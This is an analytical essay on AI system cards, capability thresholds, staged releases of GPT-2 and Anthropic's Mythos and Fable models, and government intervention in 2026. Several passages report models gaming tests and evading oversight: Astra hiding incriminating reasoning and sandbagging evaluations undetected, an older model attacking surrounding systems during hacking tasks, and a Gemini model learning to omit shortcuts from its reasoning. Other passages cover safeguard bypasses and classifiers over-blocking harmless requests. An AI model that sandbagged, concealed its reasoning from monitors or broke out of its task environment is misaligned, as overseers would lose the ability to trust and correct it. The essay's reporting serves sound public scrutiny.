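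A day is a short time to look for rare behaviour. Anthropic reports in the card that it found problems in its safety processes after using the model internally, and that early internal versions took some actions it considered problematic. Late in testing, it also discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and rely too much on monitoring the model's written reasoning. OpenAI later adopted a similar precaution. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra had to pass alignment tests and spend an initial period in restricted use before it became widely available to staff as a coding agent.

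Anthropic found in testing that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Largely for this reason, the company offered it only to a small number of partners, for defensive security work. According to a footnote in the card, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

The footnote makes sense because Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, the ability that led the company to withhold the model. Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks of the kinds the policy does cover remained low, and thought the risk from new biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. It therefore made its most restrictive release decision to that point outside its own framework. Anyone using the policy to predict how Anthropic would release Mythos Preview would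 probably have expected an ordinary launch.

This is a reason not to treat a restricted release as proof that a model crossed a published danger threshold. It also shows that a company can take precautions beyond those its framework lists. Five days before publishing the card, Anthropic revised the policy to clarify that it may pause development or deployment even when no commitment requires it to.

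### Thresholds that depend on judgement

Mythos Preview scored at or near the maximum on many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so those tests could no longer measure the full extent of its abilities. Anthropic acknowledges in the card that it now relies more on subjective judgement. It looked for acceleration in past results, a method it calls noisy and backward-looking, and asked employees about the model's strengths and weaknesses, which it says produces inherently subjective reports. In February, Anthropic (2026) had already conceded on its page of policy updates that ruling out an automated-research threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

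The hardest decision about Mythos Preview was whether it had crossed the threshold for automated research. The model had improved faster than the previous trend, as one would expect if AI had begun to speed up AI research. Anthropic attributed the gains to other causes and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Outsiders can partly check the trend by comparing benchmark scores, but they can't check Anthropic's explanation because it depends on how the company trained the model.

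The company has also found the thresholds hard to define. On April 2 it clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" refers to overall AI capabilities rather than researchers' productivity. In July it added that a steady pace of progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

Anthropic made a similar change to its threshold for new biological weapons. It noted in the card that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" to the groups in question just by making them more productive. The company judged Mythos Preview by the threshold's intended meaning and said it would probably revise the wording. It did so in May, and the test is now whether a model can functionally substitute for scarce experts.

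Such corrections can be reasonable, because a threshold that nearly every model crosses is useless as a warning. But they also make it hard to interpret an announcement that a model is below the threshold without knowing which version of the threshold the company used. Anthropic makes the changes easier to follow by keeping old versions of the policy online, listing the changes in each new one, and, for several versions, publishing a marked-up copy.

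### Which version the company tested

Developers save snapshots of a model as it changes during training. Anthropic states that the results in the Mythos Preview card come from the final snapshot with its safeguards, unless the card indicates otherwise, but the exceptions include some of the most important tests.

Anthropic ran its automated tests for chemical and biological weapons on several snapshots and on a helpful-only version, which has no safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test. Tests with human experts take much longer, so for those it used a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot. In these tests, specialists compared the model's help with that of human experts and other sources. Biologists with PhDs also used the model to try to construct plans for a catastrophe, and every plan had at least one critical shortcoming.

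A company might report the highest score among several snapshots to err on the side of caution. Suppose three snapshots score 40%, 55% and 48% on a test of weapons knowledge, the company releases the one that scored 48%, and it would worry about any score above 60%. If even the highest-scoring snapshot, tested without safeguards, stays below 60%, the released model probably does too. Removing the safeguards for the test is also cautious, because a refusal would hide what the model knows and an attacker might get around the refusal.

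The same choices make the card a poor guide to what a customer will see. The released model in the example scores 48%, and with its safeguards on it might refuse nearly every question. If the best scores on different tests come from different snapshots, the results don't all describe the same model. A researcher who repeats the tests on the live service and gets lower scores can't tell whether the developer changed the model, the safeguards blocked some answers, or the published figures came from another snapshot.

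The estimate of maximum risk also has a weakness. Anthropic compared scores on automated tests to show that the snapshot the experts tested was about as dangerous as the released one. But two snapshots can both get top scores on an easy test and still differ on harder work. The comparison is therefore least informative where the automated tests have become too easy, which is also where the company most needs its experts.

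The hacking results in OpenAI's September 1 announcement show what Astra can do with the access given to approved defenders, not in its default form. In one alignment test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI ran this test without its cyber safeguards and cautions that the figures do not describe normal use.

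Comparisons between cards are harder still. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that its scores for previously launched models "may reflect later versions of those models" and may differ from the scores it published at launch. It adds that its graders, datasets and policies change over time. If GPT-5.6 Sol's scores differ between its own card and Astra's, the difference could come from a change in Sol or in the test.

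OpenAI's framework does not require new tests after every change to a model. OpenAI tests again when an update brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability, or when a change in deployment means the old reports no longer reasonably apply. It ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for models that it compresses, distils or trains further from one below the framework's High capability threshold. This is a sensible way to direct effort toward severe risks, but a compressed model can still give worse medical advice or refuse different questions without becoming more dangerous in the framework's sense.

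### What a card's change log records

The Mythos Preview card has a short change log, dated April 8, the day after publication. Anthropic corrected two typos in model names and clarified the name of its internal version of a capability index. It updated its account of an outside group's findings on the model's welfare to match the group's latest report. It also removed a Claude Opus 4.6 quotation that it had wrongly attributed to Mythos Preview.

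That last entry shows that a company can mix up its models' outputs even in a carefully prepared document. Without the log, a reader who had saved the first version would have seen that the quotation was gone but not known why. But every entry concerns the document rather than the model.

The log of the Astra card, with six entries in September 2026, covers more kinds of change. Six days after launch, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. The same day it removed a chart comparing models, saying it wanted to reduce confusion. On September 22 it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test. The entry gives neither the old scores nor the new ones, so a reader needs a saved copy of the earlier card to see how much they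 changed. Anthropic's corrections to its Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cards, by contrast, included some before-and-after figures.

OpenAI also used the log to announce new appendices on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on dots, a product made up of always-on agents that run on Astra. Someone looking for GPT-6 Luna's safety results therefore has to know to look in another model's card.

### How open weights change the test

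A developer can't recall model weights after publishing them, so it has to consider before release what the most capable attacker could turn the model into. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for tests that include further training (fine-tuning) when the company plans to release weights.

OpenAI put this into practice in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI describe trying to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. They trained it to comply with harmful requests. For biology, they trained it further on tasks relevant to creating a threat and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on security challenges that require breaking into a system and retrieving hidden text.

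The maliciously trained model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below High in both areas. Existing open models from other developers came close to the maliciously trained model on most of the biology tests without such training. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High and that releasing it would not substantially advance what people could already do with open models.

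The method is demanding because few attackers have OpenAI's staff, training methods and computers, but it may not be demanding enough. OpenAI's framework treats any one-time measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. OpenAI can repeat the test on gpt-oss next year but can't act on the result, so the margin below the threshold had to allow for methods that nobody had invented yet.

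The second comparison also has a weakness, because a series of releases could together increase risk a lot even if each developer can truthfully argue that its own model adds little to existing open models. The gpt-oss figures support the claim that this release made little difference at the time, but they don't show that the total risk from open models was acceptable.

### Late and missing cards

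A system card is most useful to people deciding whether to rely on a model if it is published when they get access. In spring 2025, two major developers each released a model without publishing its system card at the same time.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, and published its model card on April 16. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card once the model was generally available. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said the card was sparse and had arrived weeks after the public could use the model. He argued that this made it impossible to verify whether Google was keeping its public commitments. Calling the release experimental does little to justify the delay, because millions of people can use a model with or without that label.

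OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14, 2025, without a system card. A spokesperson said this was because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That reason had some merit, since OpenAI already had more capable reasoning models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that system cards are the industry's main tool for transparency about safety testing. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued that GPT-4.1's improved performance made a safety report more important. In May, OpenAI launched a web page of safety results for its models, including GPT-4.1.

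In both cases, whether the public got a report depended on the developer's own label. Such labels still matter, because OpenAI commits to publishing test results for "major deployments", and Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a new risk analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model in internal use, Anthropic has 30 days to do so, starting only when it determines that the model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones, so staff could use the model for some time before the 30 days start.

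Developers have since improved how they document prominent launches. OpenAI published Astra's card on the day of release, and Anthropic published one for Mythos Preview even though most people could not use the model. Laws in California and the European Union now require developers to disclose some of this information.

### What developers reveal voluntarily

Companies sometimes publish findings that reflect badly on them. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to do badly on an evaluation without being caught, it succeeded. OpenAI stresses that Astra was following instructions in that test, and that it otherwise broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

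*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) gives another example. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly also applied to a model's written reasoning. The model then openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had taught the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, which made that reasoning less useful for monitoring.

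No outsider could have discovered this by using a finished model, because the evidence was in Google's training records. The disclosure is useful to other developers, who could make the same mistake, and it gives readers a reason not to trust a model's reasoning just because it looks clean. But Google chose which mistake to describe, so readers can learn from the account that such errors happen but not how often.

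### Outside assessors with inside access

GovAI notes that Anthropic's new risk reports still rest largely on self-reporting. The policy provides for outside reviewers who receive a nearly complete copy of a report and publish their criticisms. But Anthropic has to arrange such a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out information that a reader would need to assess the risk. Mythos Preview, the model that most worried Anthropic, had not crossed that threshold, so it would not have triggered a review automatically.

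Late in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and let outside assessors work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

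OpenAI followed in November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings. Before publication, OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

People with this kind of access could in principle compare the snapshot described in a safety report with the one on the company's servers, which no reader of a system card can do. Whether they do depends on the terms of their access. An assessor who agreed to test alignment may never look at the software that routes customers' requests. The comparison with bank examiners is also limited because the law gives examiners their access, while METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it.

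The power to redact matters less if assessors can say that something is missing and whether it affects their conclusions. Anthropic's policy provides for this by having reviewers of its risk reports comment on whether the redactions were justified. Delay could matter more at the current pace of releases. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and had replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, so a report delayed by two or three months could describe a model that most customers no longer use.

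## Case histories of staged releases chosen by developers

The staged releases of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026 are both well documented. Each developer first held its model back, then released it in steps. OpenAI eventually published the whole model, but Anthropic has kept the weights of every Mythos version private, so outsiders have been able to check much less of what it reported.

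### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could write several fairly coherent paragraphs on a given subject. The company released a model about 8% of the full model's size at the same time. It withheld the full model's weights, training code and data because it worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It acknowledged that some researchers could build their own copy, but hoped that few would do so at first and that the field would use the time to discuss what to publish.

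In May, OpenAI began calling this approach staged release, with each step adding a larger version of the model.

| Month in 2019 | Model released | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Listed possible misuses |
| May | 355 million | Began sharing the two larger models with partners |
| August | 774 million | Published early results from four research partners |
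| November | 1.5 billion | Published a detector for the model's text |

OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, so the same model can appear under two labels in documents from that year.

The partners studied questions that OpenAI had only raised in February. In a Cornell University study, 72% of one group found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for *New York Times* articles, although a person had first picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples. In a later survey, people gave the 355-million model's text a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model's 6.72 and the full model's 6.91. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said the small increase in score over the 774-million model had made it more inclined to do so. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists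 could train GPT-2 further to produce propaganda.

Detection went less well. In August, OpenAI estimated that a useful detector would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. The one it published in November caught about 95% of the full model's text. If a website got a million posts a day from real people, a detector that misjudged 5% of them would wrongly flag 50,000, compared with 1,000 at 99.9% accuracy.

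OpenAI also watched for misuse of the smaller models and found no strong evidence of it. That was only mildly reassuring, since people who pass off machine-written text as their own try not to be noticed, and the smaller models were less useful to them. OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

The digital rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had shown the full model to journalists before researchers and had published a list of risks instead of a proper assessment. It also rejected OpenAI's comparison with responsible disclosure, the practice of waiting to publicize a software flaw so that it can be fixed first, because nobody could patch convincing fake news and OpenAI had set no date for full release. The complaint about access may have had some effect. VentureBeat reported in the week of the announcement that OpenAI had considered giving vetted researchers access, and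 by May it was doing so. The objection to the comparison still holds, because detection, the nearest thing to a patch, was not good enough when the full model came out.

Copies of GPT-2 appeared before the final stage of its release. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe how two master's students with no experience of language modelling built a 1.5-billion-parameter version with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They published the weights, arguing that such models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some replicators chose not to publish their copies. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recounts that Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, planned to publish a replica in defiance of OpenAI but changed his mind after talking to the company and others.

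Other developers had already released larger models by November, so the last stage protected very little. OpenAI kept to its schedule mainly to give the field an example of a complete staged release. Its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes staging as a way to gain time to weigh risks and benefits as models grow. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that staging was not particularly useful for a model so easy to copy but might set a precedent.

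The staged release gave the public measurements of how convincing the generated text was, and how hard it was to detect, before the full model was available to everyone. For nine months, most researchers had to trust OpenAI's description of that model. Since November 2019, anyone has been able to download the weights and repeat the tests.

### What Project Glasswing found

The Mythos case fits the software-security argument much better, because defenders can fix the flaws in their software. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Mythos Preview would go to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, donated $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within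 90 days. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon and wanted the partners to find and fix flaws first.

Anthropic described three flaws that maintainers had already patched, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. For many others, it published only a cryptographic hash of its report, a short code calculated from the text that changes if even one word changes. This keeps the details from attackers until Anthropic releases the full report, when readers can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had written that same report by April. A matching hash can't show that the flaw is serious or that the model found it without help.

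The clearest early result came from Mozilla, whose *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities identified by an early version of Mythos Preview. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. This was not a controlled comparison, because Mozilla's team had more practice by the second search and may have searched harder, though it had also already removed the flaws Opus 4.6 had found. Mozilla saw no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, so the gain was in speed and quantity.

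Anthropic published *Project Glasswing: An initial update* on May 22, 2026, halfway through the promised 90 days. By then, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the internet's traffic, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep cyberattacks. Anthropic gave totals and examples for its partners but did not list the flaws, because most users had not yet installed patches.

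Anthropic gave more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects, in which Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical severity. Reviewers, most of them at six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 were real flaws and that 1,094, or 62% of those checked, deserved the high or critical rating. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 such flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

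Anthropic offered three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers still had time under the usual 90-day deadline, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Several had asked the company to slow down. Mozilla could move faster because it was fixing its own code with its own staff.

Nearly five months into the project, patching had progressed only a little. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws. Anthropic counted 26,153 findings in all, but only 2,736 were in the ledger. Of those, 202 were marked as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, and most of the rest were waiting for maintainers to act. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, about twice as many as the ledger.

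Garrity cites the withdrawals as a reason to doubt Anthropic's figure that 91.4% of findings are real. The ledger isn't enough to confirm or refute this, because fixed and withdrawn findings together make up only a sixth of it, and a real bug may be withdrawn because the project doesn't count it as a security problem. The evidence on severity is stronger. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity levels and the maintainers put 51.3%. Anthropic's reviewers had also downgraded many flaws in May, so the early headline numbers for open-source software probably overstated the danger.

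The public learned from Glasswing that a model with these skills existed, two months before most people could use one, and Garrity could check the ledger only because Anthropic had published it. But almost nobody could run Mythos Preview to compare it with other models. Independent researchers were later able to check GPT-2, but they did not get that chance with Mythos Preview because Anthropic never planned to make it generally available.

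### One model with two sets of safeguards

On June 9, Anthropic launched a newer model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was available to anyone, while Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, was limited to vetted users.

Safety classifiers screen each request to Fable 5. If they flag it as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (here, using Claude's answers to train a competing model), the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. For example, if someone asks Fable 5 to redesign a login page and then asks how to break into it, Opus 4.8 answers only the second request. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, customers can also choose to have flagged requests refused.

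Anthropic's early data showed no such fallback in more than 95% of sessions, but the rate varied widely between users. At launch Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a biologist might hardly have used Fable 5, while someone writing advertisements might never have noticed the classifiers. Anthropic admitted that the classifiers would stop some harmless requests and that it had accepted this to release the model sooner. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers.

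The classifiers also have to withstand attempts to get around them. In a bug bounty, a programme that pays for reported weaknesses, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on almost any request. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic's stated aim was to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could catch them before people used them widely.

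A week before the launch, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built sufficiently robust safeguards. Anthropic may have been looking for safeguards that were both strong and precise, then settled for strong ones that blocked too much. Or it may have finished testing that week. Readers can't tell which from the two announcements, and the difference matters for judging how much evidence lay behind the decision.

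Anthropic continued to pair a public model with a restricted one in later versions. In the system card for version 5.1, it calls them two configurations of one model.

| Date in 2026 | Public version | Version for vetted users | Reported change in safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | None | Mythos Preview | |
| June 9 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8 |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 | 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and about 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users |
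| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | 55% less likely than 5.1 to block safe requests by mistake |

The September figures come from Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* and the November one from Deutscher (2026), *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*. Both outlets were repeating Anthropic's numbers. Customers can't tell from a 55% cut how often to expect a mistaken block, because the rate could have fallen from 10% of harmless requests to 4.5%, or from 1% to 0.45%. Axios wrote of fewer cybersecurity interventions, while MacRumors (2026) wrote of fewer false positives. The difference matters because a drop in false positives is an improvement, but a drop in all interventions could also mean that more dangerous requests are getting through.

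Fable 5 originally had one restriction that users could not see. When someone asked for help building highly capable AI, Anthropic made the answers worse, using methods that included rewriting the request and applying steering vectors, which are adjustments to the numbers inside a model as it runs. Anthropic had disclosed this in the system card. Dean W. Ball, an AI policy analyst, called it "shockingly hostile", and Anthropic soon replaced it with either a refusal or an answer from a weaker model, notifying users in both cases. A researcher who tested Fable 5 on machine-learning work in those first days without reading the card could have mistaken the restriction for a limit of the model's ability.

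The names can also mislead, because Anthropic's June announcement uses "Mythos 5" for two versions with different safeguards. The version for security partners lacks the cybersecurity safeguards, while a planned version for biologists keeps those but drops the ones on biology and chemistry. Elsewhere in the announcement, Anthropic calls the biologists' version Fable 5 with safeguards removed. A score reported for Mythos 5 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which safeguards were on.

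The public can learn something about the restricted model, Mythos, by testing Fable. The two perform about equally on ordinary work, so a test of Fable's general coding also describes Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research, and attributes the gap to tasks on which the safeguards intervene. The public cannot measure Mythos's hacking ability this way. Anthropic reports cybersecurity scores only for Mythos 5.2, and a member of the public who tried to reproduce them on Fable 5.2 would mostly be testing the classifiers.

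### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic launched Fable 5 exactly nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. Landolt and colleagues' release game favoured a window of 12 weeks with one flaw to fix and 24 weeks with two, so Anthropic's window looks short.

Some defenders had much more time than others, however. Many of the first partners had used the model for several weeks before April 7, so their head start may have been close to 12 weeks. About 150 more organisations in fields such as power, water and healthcare joined on June 2, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. They had at most seven days before Fable 5 came out.

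It is also unclear when the window closed. In the game, it closes when the attacker gets the new model, but an attacker who opened a Fable 5 account and could not get past the classifiers still had only Opus 4.8 for hacking. That attacker had to wait until Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, about 17 weeks after April 7. An attacker who could defeat the safeguards waited nine weeks, or somewhat longer if the US government's suspension of both models in June delayed them. The defenders kept some advantage throughout, because Glasswing partners could move to Mythos 5 on the day Fable 5 was released.

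The patching figures fit Commey's point that a window's length matters less than how fast defenders deploy protection. By day 45, maintainers had patched about one in seven of the serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and Anthropic still had 827 more confirmed serious flaws to report.

Both safety and computing capacity affected who got Fable 5 and when. Anthropic planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions for two weeks, then charge extra for it until the company had enough computing capacity. If Anthropic had not explained this plan beforehand, an outsider who saw subscribers lose access on June 23 might have suspected a safety problem.

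### Who gets trusted access

Anthropic began by choosing its partners and later let people apply. It estimated that, for most of the organisations that joined in June, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. In October it expanded its verification programme for security professionals to three access tiers and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them, Specialized Access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that customers on any paid plan can apply but free users can't. Biologists apply through a separate programme.

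As a condition of access, Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. It promises not to train models on this data and to log every time an employee views it. Some businesses promise their clients that no supplier will store the clients' data, and in September Anthropic announced a system meant to allow monitoring without breaking that promise. With Mythos 5.2, the monitoring will run automatically on data stored in the customer's own systems. Some security customers can keep their existing arrangements until the new system is ready.

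OpenAI also restricts its strongest hacking tools, as the Daybreak programme and the launch of GPT-6 Astra showed. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, OpenAI gives unrestricted access only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

For vetted users, Anthropic mostly removes safeguards from a model that the public already uses, while OpenAI also offers specially trained models, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber. Tests of OpenAI's public models are therefore a weaker guide to what its vetted users have, because the weights may differ as well as the safeguards.

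The models' published scores are hard to compare. Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2 lists 76.3% for its own model on a cybersecurity test and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but according to a footnote, the two companies' scores are based on different tasks. The 15-point difference could reflect better hacking or easier tasks, and few people outside the two programmes could run both models to check.

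### Objections to restricted access

Many critics see restricted releases as advertising. Machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of hyping GPT-2, and critics made similar complaints about Mythos. The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a post on his blog Schneier on Security. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it.

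The evidence is against Schneier on the model's ability. Mozilla's fixes went into a real browser, and the UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests. XBOW, an independent security company, also found Mythos Preview well ahead of existing models at attacking websites. Publicity may still have played a part in the decision to restrict the model. A company can worry about a model and also benefit when newspapers call it too dangerous to release. Anthropic could also still earn revenue from the restricted model, because it charged partners who had used up their credits two and a half times what it later charged for Fable 5.

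Schneier's complaint about secrecy is partly about the normal rules of disclosure, which keep unpatched flaws secret. Those rules allow a company to publish accurate totals, but five months later Anthropic's ledger and dashboard still showed different numbers of fixed flaws.

Unequal access is a harder objection to answer. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that the companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools, in an industry where firms used to compete on talent and data. A small security firm without access may lose business to one that has it, even if its staff are better. Countries without access may be at a similar disadvantage. The June expansion reached organisations in more than 15 countries, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial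 Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access. By September, only US companies and individuals could use Mythos 5.1, according to MacRumors.

Anthropic's best reply is that fixing widely shared software protects people who never use the model. A clinic in Portugal that installs Firefox 150 gets all 271 fixes, but Glasswing doesn't help with the clinic's own booking system, which no partner has any reason to examine. The clinic could use a public model to check that system. Anthropic sells a scanning tool that runs on its public models, and in three weeks businesses used one of them, Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. The public models were weaker at finding the most sophisticated flaws, so the tool narrows the gap between partners and everyone else but doesn't close it.

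Critics of both releases also pointed out that rivals would soon catch up. Two students copied GPT-2 within about six months. On June 2, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and about two months later GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Anthropic said it started Glasswing because it expected rival models, so their arrival doesn't show that the head start was a mistake, but it is a reason not to use that time to find more flaws than anyone can fix. Anthropic has since moved some of its money towards repairs. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a fund with $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers. One of the fund's three priorities is patching live flaws in widely used projects.

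## Case histories of releases changed by the US government

OpenAI decided for itself how to stage the release of GPT-2, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In June 2026, the US government began to influence these decisions. It invited developers to show it their strongest models before release, made Anthropic withdraw two models it had already launched, and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of another model. Anyone who treats a restricted release as a sign of risk now has to consider officials' reasons as well as the company's.

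### The June 2026 executive order

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models have crossed it.

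The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer that takes part can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early. According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, the White House first proposed a 90-day review window. It postponed a May signing ceremony over concerns about American competitiveness and then cut the window to 30 days.

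Under the order, the government can have a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners". The partners' stage has no set length, so the government could get the model more than 30 days before the public does. If the makers of the imaginary Larch 2 plan to give it to partners on October 1 and to everyone on November 12, the government could start testing on September 1, 72 days before the public release.

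The order's tests cover only hacking. The order does not mention chemical and biological weapons, which take up much of the companies' own safety frameworks. Some government testing is separate from the order. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models for evaluations led by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

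The order does not require the government to publish the benchmark, the threshold, the test results or the names of the covered models. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". An NSA designation would be useful evidence about a model's hacking ability from a source that does not sell the model, but the public would learn of it only if the government or the developer announced it.

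Other parts of the order deal with the shortage of people to fix flaws. The Treasury and other agencies had 30 days to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, and help prioritise and distribute patches. The order also directs the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These are the defenders that companies' early-access programmes are most likely to miss. However, the only grant money the order mentions is for developing tools that detect flaws, and maintainers already have more reports than they can handle.

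The order's section on model review cannot be used to create a mandatory licence or approval process for new models. But the order leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, three days after launching Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred every foreign national from using either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's noncitizen employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because the directive took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality. Its other models kept running. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known action of its kind under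 US export-control powers.

Most of what the public knows about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), posted the same day, the company said the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, but said it had received only verbal evidence of this.

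Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on June 30, 2026, gives a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had found a technique that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's first statement had described the flaws as minor and already known, and had not mentioned the code.

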